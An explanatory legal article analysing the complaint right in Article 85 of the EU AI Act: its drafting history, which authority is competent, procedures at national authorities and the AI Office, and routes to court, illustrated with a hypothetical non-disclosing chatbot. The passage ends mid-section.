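# The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act

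## What Article 85 says and how it entered the Act

Article 85 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives every person and organisation the right to complain to a public authority that someone has broken the Act. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it product-safety legislation "at heart". It treats AI systems like products that have to be safe, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. For most other systems it requires little beyond transparency, for instance that people can tell when they are talking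 to a machine.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells CV-screening software is a provider, the employer that buys it is a deployer, and the job applicant is neither. Market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They are public authorities that check whether products on the market, including AI systems, follow EU rules, and they can order changes, withdrawals and fines. Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, which inserts the Act's own definition into the text of the article, describes them as the national authorities that act under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020,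 the EU's general law on product checks.

### The wording

Article 85 is two sentences long. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* gives the text, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* includes the same right in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. Lawmakers amended much of the Act that month but did not change Article 85.

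"Any natural or legal person" may complain. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation with its own legal status, such as a company, association or public body. The article sets no residence requirement and does not require the complainant to have used the system or been harmed by it. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, also concludes that the complainant needs no specific interest. Nor does the complainant need a mandate, meaning authorisation from someone the system has affected. A digital-rights association can therefore complain in its own name about a system that none of its members has encountered, and a company can complain about a competitor.

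The complainant must have "grounds to consider" that an infringement has occurred. This is less than proof, and a comparison with another rule in the Act suggests that the threshold is low. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added a rule for national authorities that want the AI Office to investigate a company. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for certain AI systems and the large models underlying them. The national authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion and must set out the facts and the provisions at stake. Article 85 has no such list of requirements, though an unsupported assertion would presumably still fail because the complainant must have some "grounds".

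The complainant must allege "an infringement of the provisions of this Regulation". This can be a breach of any duty in the Act, whether it falls on a provider or a deployer. A bad result alone is not an infringement. For example, if CV-screening software wrongly rejects an applicant but its provider and the employer did all that the Act requires, the applicant has no grounds for complaint under Article 85, even if they have a claim under discrimination law.

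Complaints go to the "relevant" authority, which can take some work to identify because the Act has no single regulator. Financial supervisors oversee many systems that banks use, data protection authorities may be responsible for police systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The AI Office is now the relevant body for some systems. The article also does not specify which country's authority a complainant should choose.

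Under the second sentence, complaints "shall be taken into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities", so an authority that discarded them unread would be in breach. But the sentence does not require the authority to investigate, reach a decision or reply. The authority must also handle complaints under "dedicated procedures" that it sets up itself, so much of the right's value in a given country depends on rules outside the Act.

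Article 85 opens with the words "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies". A judicial remedy lets a person have a court review what an authority or a company did or failed to do. Complaining under Article 85 does not replace or use up such a remedy, so the rejected applicant can write to the market surveillance authority and also sue the employer.

### Recital 170 and the neighbouring articles

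Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no rights themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, which explains Article 85, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights suffer from the use of AI. The right to complain adds to those remedies and is open to anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act.

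The lawmakers assumed that other laws would help a person who has been harmed, so they saw no need to build a full procedure for that person into this one. The recital's account fits a little awkwardly with the heading of the section that Article 85 opens, "Remedies", but it seems more accurate than the heading. A complaint may lead an authority to correct or withdraw a product, but nothing in Article 85 promises the complainant compensation or a new decision.

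Articles 86 and 87 fall under the same heading. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act.

### From no right to a short one

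The Commission's proposal of April 2021 included no right to complain. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the omission that year in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the text. *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, from EIPA, a training institute for public officials, also notes that the original draft offered no redress to people harmed by AI. The gap was slightly narrower than it appeared from the proposal alone, because the proposal applied Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems, and that regulation already required authorities to have procedures for following up complaints.

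The member states' governments acted first, through the Council. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) sets out the negotiating position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. Its Article 63(11) allowed any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant authority, which was to take the complaint into account and handle it under its dedicated procedures. The paragraph cited the exact provisions on complaints in Regulation 2019/1020 and came last in a long article on the authorities' powers. In the covering note, the Council said the text "makes it clear" that people may complain. This wording suggests that the governments thought they were spelling out existing product law more than creating a new right.

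The European Parliament had something else in mind. Its position of 14 June 2023, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, carries amendment by amendment, added a whole chapter called "Remedies". Under its Article 68a, people and groups of people could complain about an AI system "relating to him or her", in particular where they lived or worked or where the alleged infringement took place. The authority had to inform them of the progress and the outcome. Article 68b then opened the way to court against the authority itself, on two grounds:

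- The authority had taken a legally binding decision that concerned the person or organisation.
- The authority had failed to handle a complaint, or had let three months pass without informing the complainant of its progress or outcome.

The Parliament's drafters evidently worked from data protection law. Article 68b called the complainant a "data subject", and Article 68a referred to a court remedy under "Article 78", the article that provides that remedy in the General Data Protection Regulation. Other articles in the chapter covered the explanation of decisions, whistleblowers, and collective actions by consumer organisations.

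The final Article 85 is the Council's paragraph almost word for word. It takes its title, its place under the heading "Remedies" and its opening clause about other remedies from the Parliament. It omits all of the Parliament's Article 68b and the authority's duty to report progress and outcome, so complainants can demand less from the authority than under the Parliament's version. But more people can complain. The Parliament's text would have limited complaints to individuals and groups of individuals, and to systems that related to them. Under the Council's wording, an association can also complain without naming a victim.

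The negotiators seem to have settled the right to complain well before the final deal. In a note of 25 September 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) listed Articles 60 to 68e, except 63a and 68b, as ready for political confirmation. The Council's Article 68b concerned a pool of experts and the Parliament's concerned going to court, so it is unclear which was still open. By 24 November, the Council of the EU (2023) counted Articles 60 to 85, except Article 69, as provisionally agreed, some of them subject to final checks. The last round of talks ended on 8 December. In January, the Council of the EU (2024) summarised the compromise for the member states' ambassadors under fourteen headings, none of which concerns complaints or remedies. Biometric surveillance and general-purpose AI models take up far more of the summary.

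A late request, made in November 2023, came close to what the Act now provides. In *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023), Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, asked for a right to complain that organisations could use in their own name and "without an identifiable victim". The words "any legal person" in Article 85 allow this. The networks also wanted complaints to reach the AI Office. The version of the recital that the ambassadors endorsed in February 2024 mentioned the AI Office "where applicable", but the final recital 170 does not. The connection became explicit only with the 2026 amendments, which allow the AI Office to use its powers after a complaint under Article 85.

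### What a complaint can be about now

Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But a duty can be infringed only once it applies, and many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. It also added two new bans.

| Rules | Apply from |
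|---|---|
| First bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 85; most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and for child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
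| High-risk systems by area of use (Annex III), such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a complaint will usually concern a banned practice or a breach of the transparency rules. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many tasks and be built into many systems. They are a harder case because only the Commission enforces their providers' duties, while Article 85 covers complaints to market surveillance authorities.

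The right to complain took effect on schedule, but the rules on recruitment software that would make it useful to a rejected job applicant were delayed by sixteen months. The right to an explanation under Article 86 is also delayed in practice, because it depends on a high-risk classification that takes effect only in December 2027. Even then, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules applied is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

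Under the new bans, what counts as an infringement depends on whom the complaint is aimed at. A provider infringes them if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer infringes them only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material. Someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner at home is not a deployer, because the use is personal. Criminal law may well apply to that person, but a complaint under Article 85 would have to target the company behind the app.

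Whatever the date, Article 85 does not apply to high-risk AI systems in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. These laws cover sectors such as cars, aircraft, trains and ships and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to such systems. If an AI system that should stop an industrial robot when a worker comes near counts as high-risk, for example, a complaint about it belongs under machinery law. AI systems in these products that are not high-risk are not excluded. A car's voice assistant with no safety function is not high-risk merely because it is in a car, so a driver can still complain under Article 85 if it misleads them about being a machine.

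## What happens to a complaint, at national authorities and at the AI Office

Suppose a companion chatbot called Mia never tells its users that it is a machine. Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the circumstances. This duty has applied since August 2026, so a user who spent weeks believing that Mia was a person has grounds for a complaint. Where to send the complaint depends on who developed the language model behind Mia, which the app may well not disclose.

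### Which authority is competent

By default, a complaint goes to a national market surveillance authority. This includes a complaint about Mia if a small firm builds it on a model licensed from another company.

Under Article 75(1), which the European Union rewrote in July 2026, the AI Office has exclusive competence in either of two cases:

- **Same developer:** the system runs on a general-purpose AI model, and one provider developed both. It is enough if the two providers belong to the same undertaking, which roughly means the same corporate group.
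- **Large platform:** the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or is itself one. The Commission gives services this status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

If the model's developer also offers Mia, the complaint therefore goes to the AI Office. It also goes there if Instagram integrates the small firm's version, because the platform rule does not depend on who developed the model. The Act does not define "integrated". The term presumably covers a chatbot that Instagram offers in its own message window, but not one that is only advertised on Instagram.

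National authorities remain responsible for four kinds of AI system even when the same company developed both the system and its model: systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure; systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, within the limits of Article 74(6); and systems for the administration of justice. The AI Office's complaints page, as the marketing news site PPC Land noticed, omits police, border authorities and financial institutions from its list of exceptions, but the Act prevails over the web page.

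These exceptions limit only the same-developer rule, so it can matter that a system also falls under the platform rule. ChatGPT probably now falls under both. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, and BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the EU added ChatGPT to a list of digital services under stricter legal scrutiny on 31 August 2026.

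| Version of Mia | Competent authority |
|---|---|
| A small firm builds it on another company's model | National authority |
| The model's developer, or a company in the same group, builds it | AI Office |
| A small firm builds it, and a very large platform integrates it | AI Office |
| The model's developer puts it into a talking teddy bear | National authority |
| An EU institution or agency provides or uses it | European Data Protection Supervisor |

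The AI Office's competence covers providers, and deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Suppose a dating site licenses Mia from the model's developer. A user would have to write to the AI Office to complain that the developer designed Mia without a notice, and separately to a national authority to complain that the site itself publishes unlabelled deepfakes.

### At a national authority

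Article 85 refers to Regulation 2019/1020 for what happens next. Two provisions of that regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, deal with complaints directly.

Article 11(3) requires authorities to check products on an adequate scale and to choose which ones according to risk. They must consider possible hazards and how often they occur, the company's operations, its past record, any risk profiling by border authorities, and "consumer complaints and other information" from sources such as other authorities, companies and the media. A complaint about Mia is therefore one input among several, in the same category as a newspaper article about Mia. If it is the only complaint and describes no harm, the authority can reasonably handle more urgent work first. Forty complaints about an app popular with teenagers are harder to put aside, because they are also evidence about the hazard and how often it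 occurs.

Article 11(7) requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints. It sets no deadline and prescribes no form. "Following up" seems to require more than registering the complaint, but each authority decides how much more.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a web page for the public, is more positive about complaints from individuals, calling them "an essential contribution" to enforcement. That may be right in practice, because no authority can try every chatbot in the app stores, and it will often depend on users to report the bad ones.

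Once an authority takes up the complaint about Mia, it has strong powers under Article 14 of the same regulation. The easiest first step is probably to test the app. Authorities may acquire samples under a cover identity, so an official could open an ordinary account and ask Mia whether she is human. The authority can also demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect the firm's premises unannounced, and find out who owns a website, which helps when the operator of a small app hides its identity.

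The authority has much less discretion after it finds a breach. Under Article 16, it must require the company to correct the problem without delay, within a period it sets. For Mia, the correction could be as simple as a notice at the start of each conversation. If the company does nothing, the authority must have the app withdrawn from the market or its availability restricted, and must inform the public. It can also impose a fine, which for a breach of Article 50 can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a small company, the lower of the two limits applies.

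Article 79 of the AI Act adds a stricter procedure for systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. A missing notice alone might not be enough to trigger this procedure. The case is stronger if Mia has convinced lonely or underage users that they have a human partner, and Article 79 requires authorities to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. So a complainant has good reason to describe the harm as well as the breach.

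If an authority in one country finds a product non-compliant, authorities in other countries must presume the same under Article 11(9) of Regulation 2019/1020, unless one of them has concluded otherwise from its own investigation. They may also use the first authority's evidence without further formalities.

### One complaints office in Germany, none in Denmark

All this depends on the country having an authority. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025 and name one of them as the single point of contact, to represent the others to the public and the EU.

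Germany published its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), on 28 July 2026, almost a year late. The next day the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the regulator for telecommunications, energy and post, announced that it was now the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the point for complaints. Amendments from the Bundestag mention a "central complaints office" and let the federal states name contact persons for it, presumably because some complaints will concern matters that the states supervise. A German user of the small firm's Mia therefore has one obvious place to complain, which removes much of the work of finding the "relevant" authority.

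Many other countries were further behind. In March 2026 the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states. The European Commission still listed eight in April, and those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain awaited final adoption. Latvia chose its consumer protection centre, Italy its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania its communications regulator and Ireland a government minister. A consumer authority presumably deals with complaints from the public every day, and a cybersecurity agency much less often, so they could handle the same complaint about Mia very differently. Germany was still blank on the April list, so a blank there does not show that a country lacks an authority now.

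When the transparency rules began to apply, the Danish government had yet to settle which authorities would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published on 6 August. The previous government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The industry association Dansk Industri objected that companies could not postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and had no authority to ask for guidance.

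A Danish user of the Mia app could complain in another country, since complainants need not live there. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for example, can check the app if it is also on sale in Germany. If the firm then adds a notice to the app, Danish users will probably see it too. If the firm instead withdraws the app from Germany, Danish users gain little, because the presumption of non-compliance helps them only once a Danish authority can apply it. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority, but these take a long time.

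### At the AI Office

If the model's developer made Mia, the user can fill in the AI Act Complaint Tool, an online form that the European Commission provides for systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. The complainant must:

- give their identity and contact details
- name the country where the incident occurred
- describe the alleged infringement in detail

Complainants may write to the AI Office in any official EU language and attach documents. They receive a reference number for further correspondence. The AI Office promises to treat complaints confidentially and to tell complainants if their complaint falls outside its remit. With their prior consent, it may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to an authority that protects fundamental rights. Since users often cannot tell whose model an app runs on, it seems sensible to give that consent when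 filing the complaint.

People who want to stay anonymous have to use a separate whistleblower tool. It is open only to those with a professional connection to a provider or deployer, such as an employee of Mia's developer, so ordinary users cannot use it.

A company under investigation can ask to see the evidence, so it may eventually learn the complainant's name despite the promise of confidentiality. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft regulation of 12 October 2026 that would give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards but asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, presumably including complainants.

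The AI Office has broad discretion over what to do with an admissible complaint. Under Article 75a(2), it "may" use its powers on its own initiative or following a complaint under Article 85. Since the Office can act without a complaint, the reference to complaints adds little legal force. It does confirm that the Office can start asking questions on the basis of a complaint before opening a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance.

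In Mia's case, the Office might begin with a simple request for information. The developer does not have to answer one, but it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. The Office can also demand the information by a binding decision. If it then opens an investigation, the case can end in one of three ways:

- The developer offers commitments, such as a clear notice in the app, and the Office makes them binding.
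- The Office finds an infringement, orders the developer to comply and possibly imposes a fine. Continued disobedience can cost up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day.
- The Office finds no grounds for such a decision and closes the case.

The Office must publish its decisions under the articles on commitments and non-compliance, and these seem to include decisions to close a case. So the user could at least read how an investigation ended. The Office has no similar duty to publish anything about a complaint that never led to an investigation.

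A complaint about AI in a very large platform may also overlap with a procedure under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 of the July 2026 amendments calls that Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI. If Mia were part of Instagram, the Commission might therefore look first at how Meta, Instagram's owner, had assessed the risk. The AI Office could still investigate under the AI Act.

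### When a national authority asks instead

A national authority that suspects an infringement by a company the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a). The authority is entitled to much more than a private complainant. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, say whether it intends to use its powers, or explain why not. If it goes ahead, it must also report major developments and the outcome.

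The user of the developer's Mia could therefore also write to the national authority and ask it to make the request. The authority has to substantiate such a request, so a detailed and well-documented complaint would save it work. But the authority can decline, and any answer goes to the single point of contact. Article 75(2a) does not require anyone to pass it on to the user.

These requests go through the single point of contact, so a country that has not designated one lacks the normal channel. Its residents can still use the AI Office's form, but they cannot benefit from the four-month deadline without a national authority backing them.

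### Complaints about the models themselves

The AI Office's form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. These providers must prepare technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are relaxed for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate the models, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and provide cybersecurity protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the Act).

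The exclusion follows from how the Act divides enforcement. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority only for AI systems such as Mia. It supervises the models those systems are built on under separate powers, which have their own complaints rule in Article 89(2). Only "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, may use that rule.

The small firm behind Mia is a downstream provider, so it can complain if the model's developer withholds documentation it needs. Article 89, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires more of a complaint than Article 85 does: the model provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging an infringement. The European Commission also asks the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and to email a signed form (*Complaints channel for downstream providers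 using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

Restricting the right in this way makes some sense, because downstream providers receive much of the information that Article 53 requires and are well placed to notice when it is missing. But this reason does not apply to the copyright policy or the public summary of training data, which also serve authors and publishers. A novelist who suspects that the developer of Mia's model has no proper copyright policy cannot use either complaint channel unless she also builds AI systems. She can write to the AI Office informally or sue under copyright law.

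Firms that do have the right may hesitate to use it. PPC Land points out that the firm has to complain under its own name about a supplier it depends on, and that the supplier may later gain access to the file. The Commission keeps the personal data in these files for ten years after it closes them.

### Complaints so far

Four months after Article 85 began to apply, there is no public record of a complaint under it or of an outcome. This is weak evidence about how much people use the right, because the AI Office treats complaints as confidential, some countries had no authority in place to receive them in August, and few investigations would have finished by now. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year, so some figures may emerge in 2027.

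The AI Office has begun to enforce the Act in other ways. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public's right to complain does not cover these providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55.

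## What the complainant cannot demand: procedural rights and access to a court

A user who complained about Mia in August 2026 and has heard nothing since cannot show that the authority has breached Article 85. The article sets no deadline. It does not oblige the authority to investigate, hear the complainant, give reasons or report the outcome, and it provides no appeal if the authority rejects the complaint or never answers. She also cannot check whether the authority took her complaint into account.

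Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, make this criticism in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. They call weak redress a core weakness of the Act, and they objected in March that none of the amendments then under discussion would fix it. The amendments that passed in July did not fix it either. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Lazaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

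The criticism describes Article 85 correctly. People disagree about whether the gap matters, given everything else a complainant can do, and whether a product-safety law should have filled it.

### Three laws that give complainants more

The obvious comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the Parliament's drafters copied. The Digital Services Act and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices, also have complaint procedures.

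| | AI Act | GDPR | Digital Services Act | Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Anyone with grounds | People whose data is at issue | Users, and organisations they mandate | Anyone whose rights under that Act are at issue |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account | Investigate as far as appropriate | Assess it | Investigate as far as appropriate |
| News of progress or outcome | No | Yes, within three months | Yes, under national law | Yes, under national law |
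| Right to be heard | No | Mostly left to national law | Yes, under national law | Left to national law |
| Court action against the authority | Not in the Act | Yes | Left to national law | Yes, but for inaction a country may offer an impartial expert body instead |
| Claim against the company | Not in the Act | Yes, including compensation | Compensation | Left to national law |

The GDPR gives people the right to complain to an authority (Article 77), to take the authority (Article 78) or the company (Article 79) to court, and to receive compensation (Article 82). From April 2027, a separate regulation will also let complainants in cross-border cases comment before an authority rejects their complaint.

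The AI Act's lack of a remedy is harder to defend when compared with the Data Act. The EU adopted the Data Act in late 2023, within weeks of the final deal on the AI Act, and its Article 39 lets people challenge an authority that ignores their complaint. Lawmakers therefore had a recent model that was much less ambitious than the GDPR, and they still left the remedy out of the AI Act.

Article 85 lets more people complain than the other three laws do (first row). None of those laws would let someone report a chatbot she has only read about. A GDPR complainant must have personal data at stake, and a complainant under the Digital Services Act must use the service or act for someone who does.

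### The company's side of the file

Mia's developer has much stronger procedural rights. Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority that wants to order changes to the app must normally first give the company at least ten working days to comment. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the order and tell the company how, and by when, it can challenge the order.

In July 2026, the European Union applied the same article to the AI Office's cases and added further rules. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings, including the measures it is considering, before it finds an infringement. Article 75d entitles the company to see the file, apart from confidential information and the authorities' internal documents. If the Office imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

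Much of this difference is justified, because the company may lose its product or pay millions, while the complainant risks no penalty. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects anyone in the company's position. But the imbalance may also affect what authorities do. An authority can expect to lose in court if it acts against Mia on weak evidence, but it may never have to explain to a judge why it wrongly left Mia alone.

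Complainants have no right to see the file. Under the amended Article 77, however, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the company where necessary. Once the rules on recruitment software apply, a rejected job applicant would therefore have good reason to contact the equality body too. The equality body can request only the documents it needs to fulfil its mandate, and Article 77 does not entitle the applicant to a copy.

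### What the critics want instead

The most detailed proposal comes from Italy, in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a paper Sacchetto and Carrer wrote for the digital-rights group Hermes Center and the campaign group The Good Lobby Italia. They object that Article 85 leaves the procedure to each member state, so protection may depend on where people complain. They recommend one standard national procedure modelled on the GDPR. The complainant would submit a reasoned complaint with the facts, the rule at issue and supporting documents. The authority would then investigate and could request clarifications and technical expertise. The complainant could appeal its decision.

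Italy could adopt this without waiting for the EU to act, since Article 85 leaves procedures to the authorities. But complainants, who now need only "grounds to consider" that there is an infringement, would have to identify the rule. That is hard for a person who knows only that a chatbot misled her. Letting complainants describe the facts on a form, and having the authority identify the rule, would avoid the problem.

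Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticise the enforcement system as a whole and argue that the authorities play a "secondary and reactionary role". Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and no public body approves these systems before they go on sale. On this view, the weakness of the right to complain is more serious because a complaint is one of the few ways an outsider can start enforcement. That seems right for the period before a system reaches the market, but somewhat overstated for the period afterwards, because authorities must then also carry out their own checks.

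### Why lawmakers might want a weak right

The official answer, in recital 170, is that other laws already provide effective remedies. This is true for some complainants. If Mia also misuses what people tell it, a user can file a GDPR complaint with all the rights in the table. A job applicant who suspects discrimination can sue the employer, and once he establishes a preliminary case, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate.

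Lazaro Cabrera and Maier think the recital is too optimistic. So many companies contribute to an AI system that it can be hard to tell who is responsible under the GDPR. Discrimination law leaves the individual with the cost and risk of a lawsuit, and even a preliminary case is hard to establish when the software is opaque. They also point out that the Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. Their objection is strongest for duties that exist only in the AI Act. Failing to disclose that Mia is a machine may also breach consumer law, but a user would have to argue this from more general rules.

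Another defence is that product-safety authorities have limited resources and must put the greatest risks first. A duty to decide every complaint would let complainants set the agenda. Data protection authorities already face this problem. The Austrian authority tried to turn away a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months, but in January 2025 the Court of Justice held (C-416/23) that the number alone did not make his complaints excessive. The pressure could be greater under Article 85, because competitors and campaign groups can complain without showing any harm.

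This is a good argument against a duty to investigate every complaint, but a much weaker one against a duty to send a short reasoned reply. The AI Office must already give national authorities such an answer within four months, and an authority that has really taken a complaint into account should be able to explain in a paragraph why it went no further.

### Taking a national authority to court

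Article 85 does not affect other remedies. Every member state lets people sue public authorities under some conditions, so a complainant may still be able to go to court, but those conditions vary a great deal between member states.

In the Netherlands, an "interested party" can ask an authority to enforce the law and challenge a refusal in court. The user whom Mia deceived would probably qualify, and so might an association whose statutes and actual work cover the issue. German law is stricter. The claimant must show that the authority may have violated her own rights, which depends on whether the rule protects individuals as well as the general public. If it does, she can usually sue over inaction after three months. An association that complained in its own name about somebody else's chatbot would probably fail this test, even though Article 85 allowed it to complain.

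It is an open question whether the Act's duties protect individuals in this sense. Article 50(1) is a promising candidate because it requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that fundamental rights should guide the reading of all the Act's rules, which would help the user. An authority would reply that market surveillance serves the public as a whole.

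She could also invoke Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees a court remedy to everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. National rules on who may sue have to respect it. But Article 47 helps her only if she has such a right in the first place. If an authority refused to accept her complaint at all, it would violate her right to lodge one, and she would have a strong case. It is much less clear that she has a right to have the complaint handled well.

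Her best precedent is the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-26/22 and C-64/22). German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept it for three years. Hesse's data protection authority rejected their complaints. It argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check that the authority had dealt with it, but not whether the answer was right. The Court of Justice disagreed and required full judicial review of the authority's decision.

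In Land Hessen (C-768/21, September 2024), a customer wanted the authority to fine a savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at the customer's data without permission. The bank had disciplined the employee. The Court held that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers after a breach if action is not necessary to remedy the problem and ensure compliance.

If these rulings applied to Article 85, Mia's user could have a judge review the authority's answer, though she could not demand a fine. There are good reasons to doubt that they apply. SCHUFA rests on Article 78 of the GDPR, which expressly provides the court remedy. The GDPR also requires authorities to investigate complaints, and the Charter itself requires an independent authority to oversee the protection of personal data. The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 78, and because the Parliament tried to add one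 and failed, a judge who considers that history will hesitate to read one into the Act.

A 2016 ruling on Dutch air passengers (C-145/15 and C-146/15) may be a closer comparison. The passengers wanted the national authority to make airlines pay them compensation for disrupted flights. EU law let them complain to the authority, but the Court treated such complaints as reports that help the authority supervise compliance in general, and did not require it to enforce each passenger's claim. This seems very similar to how complaints are "taken into account" under Article 85. However, the passengers could still sue the airline for the money, so the comparison holds only if Mia's user can sue the developer.

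The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 85. Until it does, access to a court will most likely depend on the country and on how directly the AI system affected the complainant.

### Suing the company

In the Muñoz case (C-253/00, decided in 2002), a Spanish grape producer complained to the British inspectorate that a British competitor, Frumar, was selling grapes under the wrong variety names, contrary to EU labelling rules. The inspectorate took no action, and Muñoz then sued Frumar directly. The rules gave traders no express right to sue, but the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce them against a competitor in a civil court, because such lawsuits supplement the work of the authorities.

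A rival chatbot company that tells its users the truth and loses customers to Mia could fairly easily rely on Muñoz, because the AI Act is also a regulation and Article 50(1) also imposes a duty to inform. An ordinary user would find the argument harder to make, since Muñoz concerned fair competition between traders.

Later rulings on product law differ on whether EU law itself requires compensation for individuals. In 2017 the Court considered the case of a patient with defective breast implants who had sued the body that certified the manufacturer's quality system (C-219/15). It accepted that EU law on medical devices protects patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law. In 2023 it went further and held that the EU rules on approving vehicles also protect the individual buyer, so member states must ensure that buyers can get compensation for damage caused by an illegal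 device that cheats emissions tests (C-100/21). Mia's user would want a court to read Article 50(1) as the Court read the vehicle rules.

National tort law raises a similar issue. German and Dutch courts both ask whether the rule the company broke is meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of loss. Even if it is, she must show that she suffered a loss. She could plausibly claim the price of a subscription she would not have bought had she known she was dealing with a machine. Most courts award less for the distress of learning that her confidant was software, and the amount may not justify a lawsuit unless many users can sue together.

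None of this helps a rejected job applicant until the high-risk rules apply.

### Taking the AI Office to court

When the AI Office handles the complaint, only the EU's own courts, not national courts, can review its acts, because they are legally acts of the Commission. Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union are relevant, but neither suits a complainant well.

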